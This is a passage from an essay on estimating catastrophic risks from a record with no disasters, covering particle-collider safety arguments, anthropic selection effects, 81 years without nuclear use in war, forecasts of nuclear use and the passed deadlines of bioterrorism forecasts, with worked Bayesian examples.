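Four of the five members of CERN's 2008 safety group worked in its own theory division. *The Black Hole Case* notes that CERN never presented this group as independent, though it had presented its 2003 panel that way. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the four CERN theorists, was also an author of the study of dense stars that the group relied on. The physicist Rainer Plaga argued that black holes that decay slowly might still be dangerous. Giddings and Mangano answered him in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*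 maintains that they dealt with only some of his points. These are good reasons for outsiders to check the calculations, although the ages of the stars came from astronomers who had no stake in the LHC.

### Strangelets and the Moon

The case against strangelets also combines theory with a natural record. Collisions between heavy nuclei, such as gold or lead, create matter hotter than a trillion degrees, but a strangelet would break apart at tens of billions of degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of making one to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets would need a high density of protons and neutrons to form, and this density falls as the collision energy rises. At its higher energies, the LHC should therefore be less likely to make them than RHIC, which had run for years and found none.

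The natural record comes from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, so iron nuclei in cosmic rays have been striking iron in its surface for billions of years. Physicists using this record had to assume that iron collisions resemble those of gold or lead, and that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive in lunar rock. Experiments at RHIC with copper, which is close to iron in size, later supported both assumptions. A separate argument, which does not depend on the strangelets' speed, is that strangelets made by collisions in deep space would eventually end up inside new stars and blow them apart, and nobody has seen such explosions. This argument assumes that strangelets would last long enough for stars to form around them.

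### Records that only survivors can read

Part of this evidence may be flawed because of an observation selection effect: if a cosmic-ray collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) therefore argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival gives a false sense of security. Even if disasters typically sterilised each region of space every 10,000 years, they say, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had been lucky so far.

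Their remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. We can still detect the masses of the other planets in the solar system, and they remain ordinary planets, so none has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Planets around other stars have survived too, as have many stars more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs are good evidence for the same reason, because losing one would not have harmed us.

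This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would travel at the speed of light and we could not see it destroy anything else before it destroyed us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Using a model of planet formation, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. An earlier safety study for RHIC had suggested that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. They therefore divided their limit by 1,000, which gave an upper limit of one in a trillion on the annual risk from accelerators.

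The physicist Adrian Kent disputed this in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so its date of formation is not evidence about the rate. The argument works only for disasters that also prevent planets from forming later in the same place. Black holes and asteroids would not do this, but vacuum decay would, so the argument seems to hold in the one case where Tegmark and Bostrom had no other evidence.

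Kent's objection to the factor of 1,000 is more serious. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, the RHIC study supported a factor of only 10, which would raise the limit on the annual risk to one in 10 billion. He also doubted that even a risk of one in a trillion was reassuring, because the loss would include all future generations.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural disasters. They argue that people who estimate these risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate them, because the worst histories left no one to record them. In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. A period that life survives contains an eruption only one time in eleven (0.05/0.55), so survivors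 would typically find eruptions in about 9% of past periods. The true rate is 5.5 times as high.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and that this exactly offsets the bias. Suppose a species has survived eleven periods and finds signs of one eruption. Among species that survive that long, this record is about four times as probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 than if it is 1 in 11. But surviving eleven periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses favours a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by the same ratio.

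Thomas also imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and whose existence never depended on it. She can infer from the record that eruptions are rare. An Earthling with the same information should agree with her, since the only additional thing he knows is that he is the Earthling.

People often explain selection effects with a fishing net. If the holes in a net are six inches wide, catching only large fish is no evidence that the pond has no small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Likewise, we could not have observed our own extinction, but that does not settle how much we learn from having survived.

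Thomas has the stronger argument, but he relies on a premise he expects others to dispute. He holds that people should match their confidence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. This conflicts with some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world. Whether he is right matters for vacuum decay, and for dangers such as nuclear war, where only survivors can count the years without a catastrophe. It doesn't affect the evidence from white dwarfs, which both sides can accept.

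### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation can give a tiny probability of disaster and still contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that when experts report a risk of one in a billion, they are giving the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

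Suppose the stated risk is one in a billion, but the argument for it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Likewise, a proof that something is impossible does not bring its probability to zero, because the proof may contain a mistake.

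Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is an optimistic rate for serious flaws. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. An argument may go wrong in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. One analysis of strangelets at RHIC took about 30 steps to reach a risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

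Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the machine, then with a world population of 6.5 billion, the second term, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for such confidence and wanted further analysis.

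That seems too pessimistic about the black holes, because a flaw in an argument for safety does not make the danger real. Even if the calculations about white dwarfs were wrong, black holes would still have to form, fail to decay and lose their charge for there to be any danger, and each of these requires physics that most physicists think unlikely or impossible. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for combining several arguments, so that one can hold if another fails. How much this helps depends on whether the arguments are independent. The arguments about decay and charge rest on related quantum principles and could fail together, while the argument from dense stars rests mostly on the well-tested behaviour of ordinary matter.

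Their example of an overlooked flaw is the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom identified five years after RHIC started running. If Thomas is right, it was not much of a flaw. But Kent's reply suggests that the attempted correction also contained errors, which supports the general point equally well.

### Igniting the atmosphere, and Castle Bravo

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had similarly considered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen and other nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Before the first test in July 1945, they had no earlier nuclear explosions to learn from. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations. They concluded that no self-sustaining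 reaction was likely at any temperature, because the air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from fusion. Discover's article of the same title adds their estimate that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to heat the air to the temperature in question.

This is a proper argument that a harm is not plausible, because it identifies the step that fails and explains why. The claim covers every temperature, so it does not require knowing exactly how powerful a bomb will be, but it is only sound if all the important reactions have been counted.

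On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the underlying theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and lithium-7 turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

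Castle Bravo shows that experts at the same laboratory, working on a high-stakes problem with familiar physics, could overlook a reaction and be wrong by a factor of two to four. It does not show that the calculation about the atmosphere was unsound, but a safety argument of this kind needs a margin much larger than that factor. The people making the argument also need to ask both how precisely they know the quantities they included and what they might have left out.

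### Whether this reasoning inflates every risk

Ord and colleagues accept that uncertainty can generally lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. When the stated risk is one in a billion, however, almost any other figure is higher, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt would lower an estimate close to certainty.

Critics also say that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible mechanism for causing a disaster, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel out. They admit that their method could be wrong but argue that this changes little. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the estimated risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined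 estimate is still about one in 10 million.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the Challenger decision with the risks of AI, discusses a related problem called Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous losses must guide our decisions, anyone can stop a project by describing a large enough disaster. The paper replies in part that we should consider who is raising the concern. It also sets the problem aside for AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. The objection then does not apply to AI, but this does not show that the claimed probabilities are correct.

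The formula follows from the rules of probability, so any inflation of the risk comes from the number chosen for the risk if the safety argument fails. In the worked example that number was one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, twice the stated risk. A critic who cites the chance of error therefore has to defend this number too, by describing a mechanism that could still cause the harm if the argument fails.

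## No nuclear weapon used in war since 1945

The argument over the LHC was about whether a mechanism existed. Nobody disputes this for nuclear weapons, because the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with them in August 1945. In early December 2026 these were still the only atomic bombs used against a population, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026), although governments had exploded more than 2,000 others in tests. It would therefore be hard to call nuclear war implausible. People disagree about the hazard rate, and 81 years without an attack are weaker evidence about it than either side tends to suppose.

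The length of the record depends on whether we mean nuclear war or any use of a nuclear weapon in war. Beres, in *The difficulty of predicting a nuclear war*, holds that there has never been a nuclear war, because the bombs of 1945 fell during an otherwise conventional one. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, expresses doubt that 1945 is much of a guide to the present. Japan did not know the weapon existed, so the United States could not have used the threat of it to make Japan surrender. The calculations below start after Nagasaki and cover any later use in war.

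### Two confident predictions

The philosopher Bertrand Russell opened his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind* by predicting that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century. Human life would end, the population would fall catastrophically and the survivors would return to barbarism, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons of war. None of the three happened in that time.

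C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent 20 years as a government official, made a more specific prediction in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. If the great powers did not agree to stop nuclear tests, he said, the arms race would accelerate, and China and several other states would have bombs within six years. In that case, he said, it was certain that "within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

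Both men were wrong about the rate. Russell gave no probability, but if he was 95% sure, his prediction implies a combined chance of catastrophe or world government of nearly 6% a year for 50 years. If we take Snow's certainty to mean 95%, it implies a yearly risk of about 26%. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without a nuclear attack would be about 3 in a billion.

Snow could fairly reply that the world did not meet all his conditions. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing except underground. China tested a bomb in 1964, within his six years, but he had expected several other states to have stocks of bombs by then. Perhaps warnings like his helped to bring about the agreement, in which case part of the forecast failed because people listened to it. But the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground and building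 weapons for decades. That was close enough to what Snow described that he should not have called the outcome certain.

Neither failure is evidence against the mechanism. Snow had argued that if enough states make enough bombs, some will go off through accident, folly or madness, and he called this a statistical truth. He is right if the risk is steady and the time unlimited. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* makes the same point with a traveller who has a 1 in 100 chance of a long delay on each flight, and so a 63% chance of at least one over 100 flights. But this reasoning does not show when an attack will happen. At 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear attack reaches one half after 69 years, and at 0.1% a year it takes almost 700. Snow went from "it will happen eventually" to "it will happen within ten years" without evidence about the rate. It is a similar mistake to conclude that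 an attack cannot happen because none has happened yet.

A missed forecast is also evidence about the forecaster. Suppose that when forecasters claim to be 95% sure, careful ones are wrong one time in 20 and careless ones half the time. A single miss is then ten times as likely if the forecaster is careless. The same miss is much weaker evidence about the risk of nuclear war, because someone who had put that risk at 10% a decade would also have expected the 1960s to pass without one.

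Snow admitted that arms control carried risks, and he spoke of certainty because he wanted his audience to weigh a limited risk against a certain disaster. "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate", he said. A one-in-five chance of nuclear explosions within ten years might have justified the same treaty, but his listeners would then have had to compare two risks.

Russell made an exception for the unforeseeable. In 2021, an article about his essay on UnHerd, a British opinion website, questioned whether it was really unforeseeable in 1950 that people might muddle through. It was foreseeable, because the United States and the Soviet Union both already had nuclear weapons and were not at war with each other. Russell gave no weight to the possibility that this would continue.

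### What 81 quiet years are worth

If the risk of nuclear use is p every year, the chance of 81 years without it is (1 − p)^81. The table gives this chance for four values of p. It also gives the probability of each value after 81 years without nuclear use, for someone who at first thought all four equally likely, and the chance of at least one attack in the next 50 years if that value is correct.

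| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 quiet years | Probability of this rate afterwards | Chance of use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 67% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.01% | 99% |

If the yearly risk were 10%, the odds against 81 years without nuclear use in war would be about 5,000 to 1. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% a year. Someone who began with equal weights on the four rates would have put the risk at about 4% for the first year and, after those 81 years, at about 0.45% for the next. The record is therefore a good reason to be much less worried than Snow was.

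The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 gives little reason to choose between an annual probability of 0.1% and one of 1%. Such a record is only about twice as probable at the lower rate, and it would take about 330 years without an attack to favour that rate by 20 to 1. The difference matters greatly to anyone planning for the next 50 years, because the chance of an attack in that period is 5% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher.

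Observation selection hardly affects this evidence. One bomb on one city would leave almost everybody alive to report it, and even a war that killed 10 million people would kill only about one person in 800. Observation selection becomes a serious worry only for a war that left few survivors, and Thomas would deny that it distorts the evidence even then.

### Laplace's rule of succession

Under the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has happened s times in n trials has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. If each year counts as a trial, 81 years without a nuclear attack give a risk of 1/83, or 1.2%, for the coming year.

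The rule follows from Bayes's theorem if we assume at the start that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n quiet years, each rate p has a weight proportional to (1 − p)^n. The probability of an attack next year is the average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

The figure is therefore only as good as the starting assumption, which is odd here. It implies that a reasonable person in 1945 would have thought the yearly risk of nuclear use was as likely to be above 50% as below it. Another prior that statisticians often use, which puts more weight on rates close to 0 and 1, gives about 0.6% from the same 81 years of data. Someone who started with an estimate of 1%, held as firmly as if she had already seen one attack in 100 years, would also get just under 0.6% from those data.

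The choice of unit can also affect the estimate. If we treat the 81 years without an attack as a single trial, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an attack in the next 81 years, whereas counting each year as a trial gives about 1 in 2. Counting 972 months instead of 81 years, however, leaves the risk for the next year at 1.2%.

The estimate changes more if we count something other than calendar years. We could add up the years each state has held nuclear weapons. The number of such states has grown from one in 1945 to nine now, and the total is roughly 500 years. Another calendar year would add nine, which would carry a risk of 1.8%. Or we could count crises. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* finds only a handful since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If there were five, the rule gives a 1 in 7 chance that the next one ends in a nuclear attack.

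Beres rejects this kind of exercise, arguing that nobody can predict nuclear war scientifically because probabilities must be based on how often such events have happened before. This goes too far, since a count of zero over 81 years is enough to reject an annual rate of 10%. But he is right to distrust anyone who offers a single figure for the coming year as though it followed from the record.

### A risk that changes

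These calculations all assume that the risk is about the same every year, which is doubtful for nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 0.1% in an ordinary year and 10% in a year with a grave crisis, and that there have been three such crises. The chance of no nuclear use since 1945 would then be 67%, so the record fits these assumptions well. The average risk would be below 0.5% a year, but that figure would describe neither kind of year. The quiet years also provide very little evidence about the danger of a crisis, and three crises are too few to measure it well. Even if the risk in each were as high as 63%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through all three without nuclear use.

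Conditions have also changed since most of the record accumulated. *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the president of the UN General Assembly noted the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, with nothing to replace it. The two countries had been under binding limits since 1972. Çeliker (2026), in *Nükleer silah sahibi ülkeler cephaneliklerini modernize etmeyi sürdürüyor*, cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate of 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. The total is still falling as Russia and the United States dismantle retired weapons, but the number mounted on missiles and aircraft rose by about 100 in a year.

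Some changes may have made the world safer, such as better controls against accidental launch. Nobody can simply add up these effects, so a forecaster has to judge how closely next year resembles the years she is counting, because their number matters less when the resemblance is weaker.

### Luck or safeguards

Feynman thought the shuttle's damaged seals were better evidence about its safety than its successful flights. The nearest equivalents to those seals in nuclear history are crises and false alarms, but people disagree about whether these show that the system is dangerous or that it works.

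The most famous is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* quotes a history by James Blight and David Welch on how President Kennedy's advisers reasoned. The "hawks" favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles removed, even at a small risk of disaster, while the "doves" wanted to minimise the risk of nuclear war, even if the missiles stayed.

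Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, Russell wrote that Khrushchev had lost his nerve at the last moment, and asked, "Can we count on this always happening?" He took Khrushchev's later fall from power as a sign that Russia would have preferred death to retreat. If he was right about that, the next leader in the same position would have had less reason to give way. A believer in deterrence can describe the same retreat as a success, because Khrushchev feared a nuclear war and acted to avoid one. The two accounts agree on what happened but differ on how often the crisis would end that way if it could be repeated, and it happened only once.

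The 1983 alarm raises the same problem. A Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched an attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. UnHerd treats this as the most disturbing explanation of Russell's failure, that he was almost right. Another officer might have believed the system. But the Soviet Union had given the post to a person who could doubt the system, and his superiors and the country's leaders would still have had to decide to launch. To illustrate with invented figures, if one officer in three would have passed on the alarm as genuine, and one such alarm in five would have led to an attack, the chance of war was about 7%. Because Petrov stopped the alarm, the incident is no evidence of how well the later steps would have worked.

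Some arithmetic limits what either side can claim. The yearly risk from near misses is the number per year multiplied by the chance that each one ends in an attack. Suppose historians agreed on a list of ten since 1945. If each had a 50% chance of ending in an attack, the chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024, so a long list is evidence that most of the cases were less dangerous than they looked. If each carried a 10% risk, the chance of surviving them all would be 35%, and the average risk since 1945 would be about 1.2% a year. If each carried a 1% risk, those figures would be 90% and about 0.12%. The absence of an attack in all ten cases therefore favours the 1% estimate over the 10% estimate by less than 3 to 1.

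Near misses, like the years without nuclear use, thus don't settle whether the annual risk is nearer 1% or 0.1%, but they do make very low estimates hard to believe. If the true risk were one in a million a year, we should not expect to find a Soviet officer deciding on his own whether an American attack was real. To narrow the range further, investigators would have to count how many independent barriers were left when each incident stopped. An alarm caught by the first of five barriers offers some reassurance, unlike one that got through four of them.

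### Deterrence and its critics

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why no one has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. The theory is that a state will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects ruinous retaliation. On this view, leaders held back, including during crises, because they understood that each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. If that is right, prevention has succeeded, and the rate of use should stay low as long as the conditions for deterrence last.

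The absence of nuclear use in war since 1945 is weaker evidence for deterrence than its defenders suggest. Suppose the yearly risk would have been 1% without deterrence and is 0.1% with it. About 80 years without nuclear use would then be only about twice as likely with deterrence as without it. Nuclear powers have also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, as the United States did when it lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did when it lost in Afghanistan. They may have feared provoking those enemies' allies, but a moral taboo or a lack of useful targets could also explain their restraint.

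Associated Press' *Nagasaki marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary as mayor says nuclear deterrence only increases risk* (2026) reports that Shiro Suzuki, the mayor of Nagasaki, called deterrence "extremely dangerous and fragile" in August 2026. He argued that the bombings of 1945 had shown that humans are capable of using nuclear weapons. The bombings did show that a government will use them, but they were not a failure of deterrence, because Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

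Suzuki has a stronger case when he argues that countries raise the risk of nuclear war by relying on deterrence. Deterrence requires forces that can retaliate quickly, and Çeliker reports that Russia and the United States hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads now on high alert. The readiness that discourages a deliberate attack also leaves little time to recognise a false alarm. States may also raise the danger on purpose. Participants in the Carnegie study's workshops suggested that a country with weaker conventional forces might put its nuclear weapons on alert to increase the risk of escalation and so show its resolve. Deterrence could therefore make deliberate attacks rarer and mistaken ones more likely, and we cannot tell how large each effect is from 81 years without a nuclear attack.

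UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference in a video message that total elimination of nuclear weapons "is the only guarantee they will never be used again", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). As a statement about possibility, this is hard to dispute, since any steady risk above zero adds up over time. But it does not address whether the risk would rise or fall while states were disarming, which is where defenders of deterrence disagree with him.

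### Current estimates

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of specialists on this question in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons incidents would kill more than 10 million people within five years. This is much narrower than any use of a nuclear weapon in war, and a single bomb on a city would probably not count.

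The median answer was 5% among the 110 experts on nuclear policy, 1% among the 41 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments), and 10% among 401 members of the American public. Answers also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' answers from 0.15% to 2.3%.

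Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' median is about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe of this size is 82% at the experts' rate and 96% at the superforecasters'. The record therefore favours the superforecasters by less than 1.2 to 1. Participants with low estimates often pointed out that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They were right to count this as evidence, but it can explain very little of the fivefold gap.

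A disagreement about deterrence does not seem to explain it either. Williams and colleagues asked both groups whether deterrence was robust or inherently fragile, and found no statistically significant difference in their answers. The groups' forecasts for nuclear explosions outside tests before 2030 are more informative. The survey separated deliberate attacks from inadvertent ones, in which a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack, and from accidents, in which a weapon explodes without any order from leaders.

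| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Deliberate detonation before 2030 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Inadvertent detonation before 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accidental detonation before 2030 | 1.0% | 0.05% |

The experts' estimate for a deliberate attack was only twice the superforecasters', but their estimate was 13 times as high for an inadvertent attack and 20 times as high for an accident. Much of the gap may therefore come from the dispute over near misses. Experts may know more about how close past incidents came to nuclear use, or they may give too much weight to the frightening cases they remember. Some may also have written 1% to mean "very unlikely", without thinking much about whether they meant one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

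It is hard to tell which group is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, and nobody has tested them on rare catastrophes over 20 years. Participants also struggled with the survey. Williams and colleagues had to drop at least one answer from 50 of the 151 because it contradicted the person's other forecasts or written reasons.

Earlier surveys asked about different events, so their figures are hard to compare. Williams and colleagues list a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts gave a median probability of 29% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. In a 2005 survey, 79 security specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20%, or about 2.2% a year. No attack occurred in that period, an outcome that had an 80% chance by their estimate.

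The Forecasting Research Institute had also run a tournament on catastrophic risks in 2022, with 169 forecasters. One question was whether nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2100. The median forecast was 8% among specialists and 4% among superforecasters, or roughly 0.1% and 0.05% a year.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely route to escalation. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records had estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* reports that their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a difference of a factor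 of four million.

The Carnegie team wanted to know whether more specific questions would bring people's estimates closer together. In three workshops in 2024, experts and forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, might escalate. Their estimates still varied enormously. They generally agreed that the most likely first use would be a test or demonstration explosion, which the study counted as nuclear use if it took place outside the country's own territory. An explosion over the open sea that killed nobody would count as use in this study but leave the forecast of 10 million deaths unresolved.

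A newer survey has a more basic problem because it measured how many people expected nuclear weapons to be used, not how likely they thought it was. Interez's *450 „expertov" má predpoveď o roku 2036. Ich názor vás nepoteší*, a Slovak news article, reports that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, questioned 447 people in late 2025. Of these, 78.5% expected no use of nuclear weapons in a conflict during the next ten years. This does not mean the group put the risk at about 21%. If every respondent had thought the risk was 30%, all 447 would have answered that they expected no use. The respondents had also largely selected themselves.

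## Bioterrorism forecasts whose deadlines passed

In December 2008 a commission that the US Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction forecast in its report *World at Risk* that, unless the world community "acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were more likely than not to use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The WMD Commission quoted the forecast in a progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*. In January 2010 it described the assessment as unanimous and said the weapon was more likely to be biological (WMD Commission, 2010). Like C. P. Snow's prediction of nuclear explosions within ten years, the forecast had both a deadline and a condition.

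No attack of the kind most readers would have imagined took place by the end of 2013, but whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as an attack. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reports that Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, said the prediction depended on a government estimate in which the attack might be a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. Bob Graham, the chairman, pointed out that the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed only five people but had cost billions of dollars in panic and investigation. In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing a biological toxin to President Obama and a senator. The letters harmed nobody, but on a loose enough reading they fulfilled the forecast. A forecast that covers everything from a harmless letter to the ruin of a city gives little guidance to anyone preparing for a large attack.

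The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the commission's report ran to more than 100 pages without explaining how it had arrived at "more likely than not". It also quoted the political scientist John Mueller on earlier forecasts by one commissioner, Graham Allison. In 1995 Allison expected nuclear terrorism against American targets before the end of the decade without a determined programme to prevent it. In 2004 he judged a nuclear attack on America in the next ten years more likely than not "on the current path", and in 2006 he repeated the forecast, still giving ten years.

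The moving deadline can be consistent with good forecasting, although Mueller took it as a sign of bad forecasting. If someone is certain that a danger is real and that its hazard rate is constant, their estimate of the chance of an attack in the next ten years should stay the same however many quiet years have passed. Anyone with some doubt about the danger should lower their estimate a little each time a deadline passes without an attack.

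### Empty drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how hope should change during a search that keeps failing. In their main example, a woman is looking for a letter. Her assistant puts 80% of her letters in her desk, which has eight drawers, and leaves the rest elsewhere. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any drawer. She opens the drawers one at a time without finding the letter.

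| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Her hope of finding the letter in the desk falls while her hope for the next drawer rises, until they meet at the last drawer. If L is the starting probability that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number already searched, then:

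chance that it is in the desk = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L/(n − iL)

The result is easier to see if we treat the 20% as two extra drawers in another room, which makes ten equally likely places. After seven of the desk's drawers turn out to be empty, three places remain, and only one of them is in the desk. The earlier formula for updating on an absence gives the same answer. If the letter were in the desk, there is a 7/8 chance it would have been found by now, so the odds that it is there fall from 4:1 to 1:2.

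Falk and colleagues also describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might telephone between 10 and 11 one morning. The geneticist was putting bottles of flies to sleep and examining them under a microscope, and if a call interrupted him, the flies would wake up and escape. By half past ten, he was right both to think it less likely that the dean would call at all and to be more nervous about starting another bottle.

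Most people get this wrong when they have to work it out. Falk and colleagues gave the problem, and a similar one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 university and high-school students in Massachusetts. Of these, 35 recognised that the long-term chance falls, 27 recognised that the chance for the next drawer or the next few minutes rises, and only 12 recognised both. None gave three correct numbers for any version of the problem. The sample was small, but an earlier pilot with 42 law students in Jerusalem had a similar result, with about one in five recognising both trends.

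About two-thirds of the answers kept one of the starting numbers fixed. Some students left the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were found empty. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten percentage points for every empty one, which gave them 10% after seven drawers when the correct answer was 33%. Falk and colleagues suggest that these students thought of the probability as a property of the desk, when it should have described what they knew about the letter.

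People also make these two mistakes when they argue about technology. A believer who keeps the probability of danger at 80% through decades without harm makes the first mistake. A sceptic who lowers the probability by a fixed amount for each year without harm makes the second, and will dismiss the danger too soon.

In a story that Falk and colleagues discuss, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. Each time a bust breaks without revealing it, he thinks the next is more likely to hold it, until he smashes the last one and finds the pearl. This calculation is correct for someone who starts out 100% sure, but it excludes the possibility that there is no pearl.

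### After the deadline

Suppose that in 2008 someone was 80% sure that there was a real threat of a major bioterrorist attack, and that a real threat had a 60% chance of producing one by the end of 2013. She would have put the chance of an attack at 48%, close to the commission's forecast. The chance of five quiet years was 40% if the threat was real and 100% if it was not, so at the end of 2013 her probability that the threat is real is:

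(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 62%

She has good reason to be less worried, but she should still think the threat is more likely real than not. A sceptic who started at 20% would now be at 9%.

Her forecast for the next five years depends on how the hazard rate changes.

| Chance of an attack in the next five years if the threat is real | Her overall chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 30% (falling hazard) | 18% |
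| 60% (constant hazard) | 37% |
| 80% (rising hazard) | 49% |
| 100% (an attack must come by then) | 62% |

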